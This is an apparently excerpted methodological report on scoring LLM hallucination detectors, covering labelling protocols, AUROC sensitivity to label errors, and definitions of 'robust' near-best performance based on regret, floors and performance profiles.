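# When a hallucination detector can be called robust: defining, testing and reporting near-best performance

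## How hallucination detectors are scored

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. The answer usually reads well whether or not it is true. Researchers call an answer a hallucination when it is false or when the evidence available to the model does not support it. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. An application can use the scores to withhold doubtful answers, warn the user, or search for better evidence.

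Papers that propose a new detector compare it with older ones, mostly on question-answering datasets, which pair each question with a short reference answer. The comparison needs the detectors' scores, which come from a formula, and a list of which answers were hallucinated. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so most papers use a program to make the list, and much of the trouble with claims about detectors starts with that program.

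### The detectors that recur

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors through one pipeline, groups them by how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only the generated text. Gray-box methods also use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, and white-box methods use its hidden states, the vectors it computes internally for each token.

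Perplexity is the simplest of the gray-box methods. In the form that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, give, it is the average negative log-probability per token:

−(1/T) Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.34. If the last probability drops to 0.05, the score rises to 1.11. Li and colleagues take the exponential of this average, which changes the numbers but not their order.

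Length-normalised entropy repeats the calculation for several answers that the model samples for the same question, then averages the results. Dividing by length keeps long answers from looking improbable just because they are long, since each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1.

Both methods count words, but a model's answers can vary in wording while keeping the same meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are all the same answer. Semantic entropy, the method used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), measures variation in meaning instead. It samples several answers (ten in the main experiments), groups those that entail each other in both directions given the question, and computes the entropy over the groups. In the discrete variant, which counts the answers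 in each group, the entropy is 0 if all ten mean Paris. If seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon, it is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. Farquhar and colleagues aim the method at what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. An error that the model repeats every time gets a low score, as it would from any detector that looks for disagreement among samples.

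EigenScore looks for the same disagreement inside the model. Chen and colleagues take one hidden-state vector for each of ten sampled answers, from the last token in the middle layer, compute the covariance matrix of the ten vectors, and average the logarithms of its eigenvalues. When the answers agree, the vectors nearly coincide, most eigenvalues lie close to zero, and the score is low. (They add a small constant, 0.001, to the diagonal so that the logarithm stays finite.)

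Effective rank is another measure of the spread of such vectors. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) stacks them into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure the stretch along each main direction. It scales these values to sum to 1, computes their entropy H, and reports exp(H). With ten vectors, the result ranges from 1, when all point the same way, to 10, when they are mutually perpendicular and equally long. Wang and colleagues interpret it as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers, so a high rank signals uncertainty.

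SelfCheckGPT needs only text. It samples more answers and checks whether they support the sentences of the first one. One variant uses an entailment model, a classifier trained to tell whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the version that Li and colleagues run, each sentence gets the average probability that a sampled answer contradicts it, and the highest average becomes the answer's score. Another variant measures textual similarity instead of contradiction.

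Supervised probes are small classifiers trained on the hidden states of labelled answers. SAPLMA, the probe mentioned most often in this report, is a small neural network. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, *PARALLAX* (2026) reports near-peak performance for SAPLMA with 250 labelled answers, roughly 15% of the training set. Probes transfer poorly to other datasets. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a simpler probe on one dataset and tested it on others, its performance fell.

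The same name can refer to different methods, which matters when a paper claims to beat "EigenScore". By default, Li and colleagues compute EigenScore from the last layer and average over tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues use the middle layer and a single token. Li and colleagues' printed formula for length-normalised entropy averages the log-likelihoods of whole answers without dividing by length. The discrepancy is worst for effective rank. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to final-layer hidden states but treats a low rank, rather than a high one, as the warning sign.

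### How the answers get their labels

A test begins with a model answering questions from a dataset. Farquhar and colleagues, whose set-up others have copied, drew one answer at a low temperature (a setting that makes the model stick close to its most probable tokens) and treated it as the answer to judge. They drew extra samples for the detectors at a higher temperature. Some datasets come with a passage that contains the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues chose to withhold these passages because the models otherwise made too few errors to study.

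A labelling protocol then decides which answers count as hallucinated. Protocols fall into a handful of families.

Word overlap with a reference answer is the oldest way to label an answer as correct or hallucinated. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the model's answer to get precision and by the length of the reference to get recall, then combines the two into an F-score between 0 and 1. An answer that scores below a chosen threshold is labeled a hallucination. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference was "1813." The model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One word of twelve matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and the F-score is 2/13,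 or 0.15. This correct answer is labeled a hallucination at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5, but not at 0.1.

A wrong answer can also be scored as correct. In one example, a model was asked how many episodes a television season had, and its output was "23 episodes" where the reference answer was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the F-score is exactly 0.5. The answer would pass under Wang and colleagues' rule, which accepts scores of 0.5 or above, but fail under Chen and colleagues' rule, which requires more than 0.5.

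Embedding similarity protocols use a language model to encode the answer and the reference as vectors, and accept the answer if the vectors are close enough. Chen and colleagues use this as a second protocol alongside ROUGE-L, accepting answers with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Entailment and alignment models, of which AlignScore is the usual example, are trained to predict whether one text supports another.

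An LLM judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and gives a verdict, and its prompt is part of the protocol. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to say, yes or no, whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected one. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a list of acceptable answers, plus known wrong ones where the dataset had them, and told it to mark an answer as a hallucination if it "introduces fabricated facts". An answer that is right on the main point but contains a made-up detail could pass the first judge and fail the second.

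Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. Li and colleagues leave them out of the test, while Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination. The choice matters because refusals can be common. In one of Janiak and colleagues' settings, Llama 3.1 8B refused 924 of 4,150 questions.

Researchers check other ways of labeling answers against human labels, but people rarely label a whole test. Janiak and colleagues had three people label each of 200 answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, had four people label each of 450. In both studies, LLM judges matched the human labels more closely than ROUGE-L did at its customary thresholds.

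### AUROC, and what one wrong label does to it

Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that ranks every hallucinated answer above every correct one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether or not perplexity includes the exponential.

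Six answers are enough to see how it works.

| Answer | Detector's score | Truth | Label from a faulty protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| B | 0.8 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| C | 0.6 | correct, but long | hallucinated |
| D | 0.5 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| E | 0.3 | correct | correct |
| F | 0.1 | correct | correct |

Three hallucinated answers and three correct ones make nine pairs. The detector orders eight of them correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. It gets the ninth wrong because it scores C, a correct answer, higher than D, a hallucinated one.

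If the labels are instead based on word overlap, and C is an answer like the one about *Pride and Prejudice*, C is labelled as hallucinated. There are then four hallucinated answers and two correct ones, which makes eight pairs. The detector orders all eight as the labels require, so AUROC rises to 1.0, even though neither the detector nor any of the answers has changed. The detector's mistake on C no longer lowers the score because the labels contain the same mistake.

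A wrong label can also lower a detector's score. Suppose the protocol labels C correctly but mislabels A as correct, as it might with "23 episodes". B and D are then labelled hallucinated, and A, C, E and F are labelled correct. The detector ranks only five of the eight pairs correctly, so its AUROC falls to 0.63.

Published AUROCs are all computed on the labels an evaluation protocol assigns. Santilli and colleagues define them as estimates of the AUROC one would get from true labels. Whether the errors in such an estimate cancel out or favour particular detectors depends on what causes them. One known cause is answer length, which can affect both the detector's scores and the labels.

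An AUROC therefore belongs to one combination of dataset, answering model and labelling protocol, here called a cell. All detectors in a cell face the same answers and labels, so their AUROCs are comparable. AUROCs from different cells are much less comparable. In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that a score describes the detector and benchmark together, not the detector alone. The unit of labelling matters as much as the labelling rule. Some benchmarks label whole answers, while others label single claims or stretches of text. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, names or sentences.

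### What past papers used

Two surveys show that scoring protocols vary widely between papers, so the errors they introduce can differ too. Santilli and colleagues list the labelling rules and thresholds of eight papers on uncertainty methods, the main kind of detector. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks and labelling rules of fourteen, several of which appear in both surveys. The table combines the surveys; a paper with two rules counts twice in the last column.

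| Labelling rule | Threshold for "correct" (Santilli and colleagues) | Papers out of 14 (Ielanskyi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE variants | 0.5 in four papers; a range from 0.1 to 1.0 in two | 5 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| BLEU (overlap of word sequences) | not listed | 1 |
| BERTScore (embedding similarity) | none | 1 |
| BLEURT (learned similarity) | not listed | 1 |
| SentenceBERT (embedding similarity) | 0.9 | not listed |
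| AlignScore | 0.5 | not listed |
| LLM judge | none needed | 5 |
| Human annotators | not listed | 2 |

The range from 0.1 to 1.0 covers almost every possible standard, from one where the twelve-word answer about *Pride and Prejudice* counts as correct to one where an answer has to reproduce the reference word for word.

Papers rarely check one kind of protocol against another. Ten of the fourteen papers use only one labelling rule. According to that survey, five papers used ROUGE, five used an LLM judge, and none used both. The tasks are also narrow. Eleven of the fourteen papers include question answering, and ten of those include no other task.

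Papers' accounts of how earlier work labelled answers as correct are also unreliable. Santilli and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues used an F1 threshold of 0.3, but the methods section of that earlier paper gives 0.5, and only for short answers. Janiak and colleagues cite the same paper as precedent for a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, though its methods section describes a different overlap measure. Ielanskyi and colleagues list Chen and colleagues under ROUGE alone and leave out their second protocol, embedding similarity. These errors aren't serious, but a reader who wants to know which labels were used when a detector came out best has to check the original paper.

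### Best or near-best under every protocol

A detector that comes first under one scoring protocol may not come first under another. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four models, and found that changing only the labelling rule changed the ranking. Janiak and colleagues compared six published detectors on Mistral 7B's answers to real search queries, with no example answers in the prompt. Effective rank came first with ROUGE-L labels, scoring 0.925 against 0.836 for semantic entropy. When an LLM judge supplied the labels, semantic entropy came first, scoring 0.729 against 0.678 for effective rank.

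The choice of protocol can also be used to make a method look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the labelling rule most favourable to each method. Perplexity reached the top three in 12.5% of cases under an average of several LLM judges, and in 44% under the rule that suited it best.

An author can respond by choosing one protocol and defending it. This is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on an unsettled dispute about labels, since LLM judges make errors and human labels cover only small samples. The author can instead claim that the detector is robust, meaning that it is best or near-best under every protocol when compared with a stated set of rival detectors and baselines (the comparison set).

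Wang and colleagues make a claim of this form for effective rank. It has the highest AUROC in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and they describe it as "highly competitive" in the other four. All twelve use the same labelling rule, ROUGE-L of at least 0.5, so the claim covers different models and datasets but does not cover different protocols.

A claim of near-best performance can also cover several protocols, which is useful when nobody can tell which one comes closest to the truth. Suppose there are three, say ROUGE-L at 0.5, embedding similarity at 0.9 and an LLM judge. A detector whose AUROC is within 0.02 of the best under all three is within 0.02 of the best under whichever one is right. Someone choosing a detector doesn't need to know which one that is, and the author couldn't pick the one that flattered the detector. The argument does require at least one of the three to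 be right, or nearly so. Three protocols that all mark long, correct answers as hallucinated would agree with one another and could still rank the wrong detector first.

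## Deciding what "robust" will mean

"Robust" can mean best or near-best under every protocol, but it has other senses, and a detector can be robust in one sense and useless in another. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that people who don't separate the senses end up using arguments for one to defend another.

A single paper can use "robust" in two senses. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) proposes CEBaG, a detector for medical questions about images, and presents it as robust to the definition of hallucination because its AUROC, averaged over datasets, stays at roughly 70–80% as the labelling threshold moves from 0.3 to 1.0. The paper's next paragraph describes the models' visual representation as robust to image noise. In three models, the log-probabilities under a rotated, cropped and blurred image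 correlate above 0.99 with those under the real one. This insensitivity is a defect, because some rival detectors work by comparing the two sets of log-probabilities and so have almost no difference to detect.

### Five candidate definitions

Write A(d, c) for the AUROC of detector d in cell c. The simplest definition requires a stable score:

highest A(d, c) over all cells − lowest A(d, c) over all cells ≤ δ

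where δ is some small number. The claim for CEBaG is of this kind. The trouble is that a coin flip passes. Random scores have an AUROC of about 0.5 in every cell, so no detector is more stable. Good detectors can fail, too, because cells differ in difficulty. If the best AUROC anyone can reach is 0.95 in one cell and 0.75 in another, a detector that reaches both has a spread of 0.20. Averaging over datasets, as in the CEBaG test, hides some of the movement, since a rise on one dataset can cancel a fall on another. And a band from 70% to 80% is about twice as wide as the gap between semantic entropy and effective rank under Janiak and colleagues' LLM judge.

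A stable rank takes care of differences in difficulty:

worst rank of d over all cells − best rank of d over all cells ≤ k

But ranks can change on trivial differences. Suppose three detectors score 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 in one cell and the order reverses in the next. The first detector has dropped to last because of a difference of 0.002, which a fresh sample of questions could easily produce. Meanwhile, a detector that comes last everywhere has a perfectly stable rank. Dolan and Moré make a related complaint in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, that ranking optimisation programs by speed ignores how large the improvement is.

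The gap to best keeps the size. For a comparison set S that includes d itself, the requirement is

[highest A(s, c) among all s in S] − A(d, c) ≤ τ in every cell c

where τ is the tolerance. This is the sense in which a detector is near-best everywhere. Its weakness is that everybody passes when the field is poor. If every detector in a cell scores between 0.50 and 0.52, they are all within 0.02 of the best, and so is a coin flip. Real cells can come close to this, as on RAGTruth, where the best uncontaminated AUROC in *PARALLAX* is 0.57.

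A floor rules out the coin flip directly:

A(d, c) ≥ f in every cell c

A minimum AUROC is not enough to show robustness when the test set is easy. *PARALLAX* reports AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.97–0.98 for two detectors on datasets where the model processes ready-made answers instead of writing its own. A baseline that uses only embeddings of the text comes within 0.05 of the detectors on these datasets, so most of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the answers. Both detectors and the baseline would pass any minimum a researcher might reasonably set.

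A floor also depends on the direction of the score. One detector in *PARALLAX* treats high variance in the model's activations as a sign of hallucination. It scores below chance on TruthfulQA, where the model repeats falsehoods confidently and with low variance. Reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.73, so the original was about 0.27. A researcher who may reverse the score in each cell after seeing the labels can never get an AUROC below 0.5, so the direction has to be fixed in advance. Li and colleagues use the same rule to set the direction for every method, because the raw direction can differ between implementations and tasks.

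The last definition concerns what happens after someone installs the detector and picks a threshold t, flagging every answer with a score above it. Two error rates matter: the share of hallucinated answers that score t or lower (misses) and the share of correct answers that score above t (false alarms). The requirement is that, with the same t everywhere,

highest miss rate over all cells − lowest miss rate over all cells ≤ δ

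and likewise for false alarms. AUROC carries no information about this, because it depends only on order. Take the six answers from the earlier example, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and set the threshold at 0.55. The detector flags A, B and C, so it catches two of the three hallucinations and raises one false alarm. Now suppose that all scores in another cell are half as large. AUROC is still 0.89, but the highest score is 0.45 and the detector flags nothing at all.

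Scores shift like this in practice. Discrete semantic entropy can reach ln 10 (2.30) with ten sampled answers, but only ln 5 (1.61) with five. An application that flags answers above 1.8 would stop flagging anything if someone halved the number of samples from ten to five to save money. Stable error rates aren't enough either, because a detector that flags every answer has a miss rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in every cell.

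None of the five definitions covers resistance to deliberate manipulation, where someone rewrites a false answer until it gets a low score.

Of these, the gap to best and the floor come closest to what someone choosing a detector needs to know. The gap shows how much better another choice could have been, and the floor shows whether this detector is any use. Fixed-threshold behaviour matters just as much in some applications, but it needs separate evidence because AUROCs don't measure it.

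### Regret and performance profiles

The gap to best is usually called regret in decision theory. An act's regret in a given circumstance is the best result any available act would have given, minus the result of the act itself. Here the acts are detectors, the circumstances are cells and the results are AUROCs. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for choosing between acts when nobody can put probabilities on the circumstances. The rule, minimax regret, is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.

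Ranking detectors by their worst gap instead of their worst AUROC keeps the ranking from depending only on the hardest cell. Suppose detector E scores 0.57 in a hard cell and 0.70 in an ordinary one, while F scores 0.55 and 0.90. E has the higher worst AUROC by 0.02, but it scores 0.20 lower than F in the ordinary cell. F is the sensible choice for nearly any purpose, and it has the smaller worst gap.

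Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when training models to work on several data distributions at once. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a case with two distributions, one noisier than the other, and two candidate predictors. Minimising the worst error selects a predictor with a worst regret of 0.21, while minimising the worst regret selects one with a worst regret of 0.03. Minimising the worst error tends to concentrate on the noisier distribution, where even a good predictor makes many mistakes. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) gives this sensitivity to unequal noise as the reason for switching to regret. The 2022 paper points out that the predictor with the smaller worst regret still won't be better on every distribution.

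A drawback of regret is that the comparison between two detectors can depend on a third. The table shows three invented detectors in two cells.

| Detector | AUROC in cell X | AUROC in cell Y | Largest gap, A and B only | Largest gap, with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | 0.20 |

Without C, A has the smaller worst gap and would count as near-best with a tolerance of 0.05. When C is included, B looks better than A, and A fails by a wide margin. Nobody would choose C on this criterion, but it changes the result because it performs very well in cell Y, which widens A's gap there.

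For this reason, "near-best" means little until the author names the comparison set. Leaving out one strong specialist can make a detector qualify as near-best when it otherwise would not. Adding weak baselines doesn't help, because a baseline that is best in no cell doesn't change the detector's gap to the best score in any cell. Ranks are easier to manipulate this way, because third out of ten looks better than third out of four even if the six added detectors are all very weak.

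Dolan and Moré worked out how to present such gaps over many tests. They compared optimisation programs, called solvers, by computing time. They divided each solver's time on a problem by the best time of any solver on that problem. For each solver, they then plotted the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ, for every factor τ. This curve is the solver's performance profile. Its height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver had the best time.

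In one of Dolan and Moré's case studies, on optimal control and parameter estimation problems, the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems. LOQO and MINOS each came within a factor of 4 of the best time on only about 70%. SNOPT was fastest less often than either, but could solve over 90% of the problems if given enough time. So the best solver depends on how much slower than the fastest a user will accept. Earlier work had used fixed cut-offs to rate solvers as "competitive" or "very competitive". Dolan and Moré object that these cut-offs were arbitrary, and reporting the full curve makes it unnecessary to choose one.

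The idea carries over to detectors with one change. Computing time has a natural zero, which makes ratios meaningful, but the useful range of AUROC starts at 0.5. A difference is easier to read:

profile of d at τ = (number of cells in which the gap to best is at most τ) / (number of cells)

At τ = 0, the profile gives the share of cells in which the detector comes first. At the chosen tolerance, it gives the share in which the detector is near-best. The worst-case requirement is that this second share equals 1, meaning the detector is near-best in every cell.

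Two other features of performance profiles are worth copying. The first is that they count failures. When some solvers fail on a problem, researchers who average times have to drop it, which penalises the solvers that solve everything. Dolan and Moré keep the problem and count the failure against the solver that failed. Detectors can fail this way too. The two with near-perfect scores in *PARALLAX* need ready-made answers in a particular format and can't run on RAGTruth, and a comparison limited to the cells where every detector runs would hide this. The second feature is stability. Changing the results on one problem out of n moves the curve by at most 1/n at any point, so in a study with 12 cells, one bad cell can shift it by at most about 8 percentage points.

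The curve still depends on which other methods are compared, as with A, B and C. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) illustrates this with three solvers, where removing NEWUOA could significantly change the comparison between the other two.

### Worst case or average

A single number for the whole set of cells can be the largest gap or the average gap, and the two can differ widely. If a detector has no gap in eleven cells and a gap of 0.20 in the twelfth, its average gap is 0.017, which would pass a tolerance of 0.02.

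The argument for judging a detector by its worst case is that most users will use it in only one cell. A hospital runs one model on one kind of question, and if its situation resembles the one cell where the detector does poorly, good results in the other eleven don't help. The worst case is also the right test of the claim "near-best under every protocol", because "every" includes the worst one. An average would only support the claim that the detector is near-best *on the whole*.

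A company that serves many kinds of question with many models has reason to prefer the average to the worst case, provided that the weights match its traffic. The worst case also tends to exaggerate a detector's weakness, because every AUROC is estimated from a finite number of answers and the largest gap tends to come from a cell in which the detector was unlucky as well as weak. Adding a cell can raise the largest gap but never lower it, so reporting only the worst case penalizes thorough testing. An author who tests three cells will usually report a smaller gap than one who tests thirty.

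The strongest objection to worst-case criteria is that a single invalid cell can decide the result. Suppose a detector has a gap of 0.01 in eleven cells and 0.10 in a twelfth, where the labels turn out to be badly wrong. The worst-case gap is 0.10, so the claim fails because of a cell that should have been excluded. The average gap is 0.0175, so the claim still holds under an average criterion. An invalid cell can also distort the average, however. If the gap in the twelfth cell had been 0.30, that cell would have contributed 0.025 to the average.

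The effect of an invalid cell depends on the kind of labelling error. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that, given enough answers, random label noise affects all detectors alike and pulls every AUROC towards 0.5. The gaps between detectors shrink too. If the labels were completely random, every detector would score about 0.5, so all would be near-best and none would clear a floor above chance. Shared bias helps some detectors and hurts others, which can create a wide gap where none exists. A worst-case floor is therefore most vulnerable to noisy cells, and a worst-case gap to biased ones.

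One option is to require good performance in most cases instead of all of them. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for models that must perform in domains they weren't trained on. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) summarises the paper's argument that optimising the average can leave a model fragile, while optimising the worst case prepares it for disasters that are unlikely to happen. The 2022 paper instead optimises a quantile, which is the level of error that the model stays under in a share α of domains. Setting α to 1 gives the worst case. For detectors, α = 0.9 would require a gap within tolerance in at least 90% of cells, or 11 out of 12. The share of cells within tolerance is the height of the performance profile at that tolerance.

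A quantile is reasonable to report, but its guarantee is weaker here than in its original setting. The 90% would apply to a new cell only if the tested cells resembled a random draw from the cells users will face, and authors choose their datasets by hand. The quantile also allows one failure out of twelve, whether the cause was an invalid cell or a bad detector.

It is better to remove invalid cells before computing any detector's AUROC in them. The author can compare each cell's labels with a sample of human labels, drop the cells that fail, and report which they were. Every remaining cell then counts, and the author can't exclude one as invalid after seeing which detectors did badly in it. This gives the worst case a clear meaning, and the author can report the average as well for readers with mixed traffic.

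### When agreement between protocols is evidence

Philosophers and psychologists use the word more ambitiously. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of deriving or measuring it agree. The procedure is to use a variety of independent processes, look for what stays the same across them, find out how far the sameness extends and what it depends on, and explain where it fails. Agreement helps distinguish what is real from an artifact of one instrument.

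Suppose that each of three labelling protocols mislabels an answer with probability 0.1. All three will be wrong about the same answer one time in a thousand (0.1³) if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if their errors have the same cause. In that second case, the second and third protocols add nothing to the first.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, make the point with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When two pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, and also given its negation, their ratios multiply. Two such results that each favour "this detector is near-best" by 3 to 1 together favour it by 9 to 1. If the second result only repeats the errors of the first, the combined ratio is still 3 to 1.

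Psychologists built a test for this problem. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguish reliability, the agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, the agreement between two very different ways. Methods can be more or less independent, so there is no sharp line between the two. They argue that every score reflects both the trait and the method. In a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the children's honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings seem to have mostly captured what classmates thought of a child in general.

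In the same way, an AUROC reflects both the detector and the labelling protocol. A detector's doing well under both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L is close to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that ROUGE variants with adaptive length ranked detectors in the same order as ROUGE-1, because the reference answers were so short. Agreement between word overlap and an LLM judge is stronger evidence. Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant validity: a measure mustn't correlate too highly with measures of something else. For hallucination labels, answer length is the obvious comparison, so two protocols should agree with each other more than either correlates with length.

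When models share false assumptions, their agreement can mislead a whole field. Wimsatt's example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they benefit a group. A dozen mathematical models by different biologists nearly all implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles and found a strong effect. He identified five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which counted against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The agreement had looked like a clear case of robustness, and some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection.

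Stegenga and Menon describe a similar case from microscopy. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists saw a structure in bacteria, the mesosome, under both light and electron microscopes and with several ways of fixing the cells. Most scientists now regard it as an artefact, and the methods had shared a technique for preparing the samples. In another of their cases, from 1944, Oswald Avery and colleagues had six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms bacteria. Critics correctly noted that all six relied on the same purification step, which could have left some protein behind, but the hypothesis was true. Likewise, a shared source of error weakens an argument for a detector without showing that the detector is bad.

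For hallucination labels, the reference answer plays the role of the sample preparation. ROUGE-L, embedding similarity and most LLM judges all depend on it. If the reference is out of date, or lists only one of three acceptable answers, these protocols can all give wrong labels at once. Li and colleagues list this dependence on the quality and completeness of the references among their benchmark's assumptions.

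It also isn't enough for two procedures to work differently. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective who finds a blond hair and a drop of type A blood, both from the murderer. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond, against 40% of the others, and the figures for type A blood are the same. Each clue alone is therefore evidence for La Jolla, by 3 to 2. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues are evidence against La Jolla, by 2 to 1. This happens even though hair analysis and blood typing have nothing in common as techniques, because it depends on how the results are related in the particular case. Stegenga and Menon concede that researchers are often in no position to know this. They do allow procedures to share an assumption if it is beyond serious doubt.

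There are two arguments for using several protocols, and they rest on different assumptions. The first, already discussed, assumes only that one of the protocols is right. The protocols don't have to be independent, and adding a near-duplicate neither helps nor hurts. The second argument is that errors with unrelated causes are unlikely to all make the same detector look better than it is. This argument works even when every protocol is flawed, but it fails if the flaws have a common source.

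If an author argues in the first way but concludes that the detector's quality has been confirmed several times, they have made the switch Woodward warns about. Forgione's *The Disunity of Robustness* shows how much the choice of meaning can matter. It applies different philosophical accounts of robustness to the Hubble tension, the disagreement between independent measurements of how fast the universe is expanding. The accounts use the same measurements but support conflicting conclusions about whether the cause is systematic error or new physics.

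### A definition to use

The pieces combine into a definition that an author can state in a sentence or two and a reader can check:

A detector d is robust over a set of cells C if, in every cell, its gap to the best member of a comparison set S is at most a tolerance τ and its AUROC is at least a floor f.

Since AUROCs are estimates, the claim also needs a confidence level. At 95%, the testing procedure would wrongly declare the detector robust at most 5 times in 100. That limit applies to the claim as a whole, across all the cells and both conditions. A complete claim might read: "The detector's AUROC is within 0.02 of the best of eight listed detectors, and never below 0.65, in all 12 listed cells, at 95% confidence."

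The tolerance of 0.02, the floor of 0.65 and the confidence level of 95% are conventions, since nothing in the data determines them. To choose a tolerance, it helps to know what a gap means in practice. If each hallucinated answer is paired with a correct one, a gap of 0.02 means that the detector orders about two fewer pairs in every hundred correctly than the best detector does. Someone might accept a gap of 0.05 for a detector that needs a single answer when its rivals need ten. For the floor, only 0.5 has a special status, as the level of chance, and how far above it a detector must stay depends on how the application uses the scores. Such conventions are acceptable if researchers fix them before seeing the results. Publishing the performance profile as well lets readers apply their own tolerance.

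The cells and the comparison set are also choices, but people can argue about them on the merits. A reader can rightly object that a dataset is unrepresentative or that an obvious rival detector is missing.

Nearness must be measured from the best detector in the set, not from another near-best one. With a tolerance of 0.02, a detector at 0.785 is near-best if the top score is 0.80. A detector at 0.77 is within 0.02 of the one at 0.785, but it is 0.03 below the top, so it isn't near-best. If each paper in a series compares a new method with the last "competitive" one, scores could fall far below the best without anyone making a false statement.

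The combined definition excludes detectors that perform at chance, because they fall below the floor. It also rules out claims based on cells where no detector reaches the floor. It doesn't guard against easy test sets, because if every detector scores 0.99, all of them are near-best and above any reasonable floor. The simplest safeguard is to apply the same definition to every detector in the comparison set and report how many pass. If seven out of eight are robust over the chosen cells, that is stronger evidence that the cells are easy than that any one detector is unusually good.

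## Choosing labelling protocols that count as separate tests

"Near-best under every protocol" means little until the author lists the protocols. A protocol belongs on the list if its labels measure what the claim is about and it can expose a weakness that the others would miss. The author has to check the labels' validity first, because a protocol with useless labels disagrees with all the others and so looks like a separate test.

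### Different criteria, one word

Two protocols can both output "hallucinated" and mean different things. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two criteria. Reference faithfulness requires the reference answer to support every claim in the model's answer. Factual correctness only requires that no claim contradicts the reference and that no specific detail is false. For an answer a, a set of reference answers R and a single claim c:

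faithfulness label = 1 if a contains some c with R ⊭ c, otherwise 0

factual label = 1 if a contains some c with R ⊨ ¬c, or some c that is specific and false, otherwise 0

A label of 1 means "hallucinated". R ⊭ c means the reference R gives insufficient evidence for the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means R contradicts c. "Specific" covers names, dates, numbers and other details that someone can look up. The formulas can give the same claim different labels because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it.

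Santilli and colleagues used a third criterion. They asked their human annotators to judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference, to allow extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction, and to ignore their own knowledge. The table applies all three criteria to the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference.

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Same meaning as the reference | Factual correctness |
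|---|---|---|---|
| Paris. | accept | accept | accept |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine. | reject | accept | accept |
| Paris, founded in 1887. | reject | accept | reject |
| I am not sure. | accept | reject | accept |
| Lyon. | reject | reject | reject |

The refusal passes under both formulas because it makes no claim at all.

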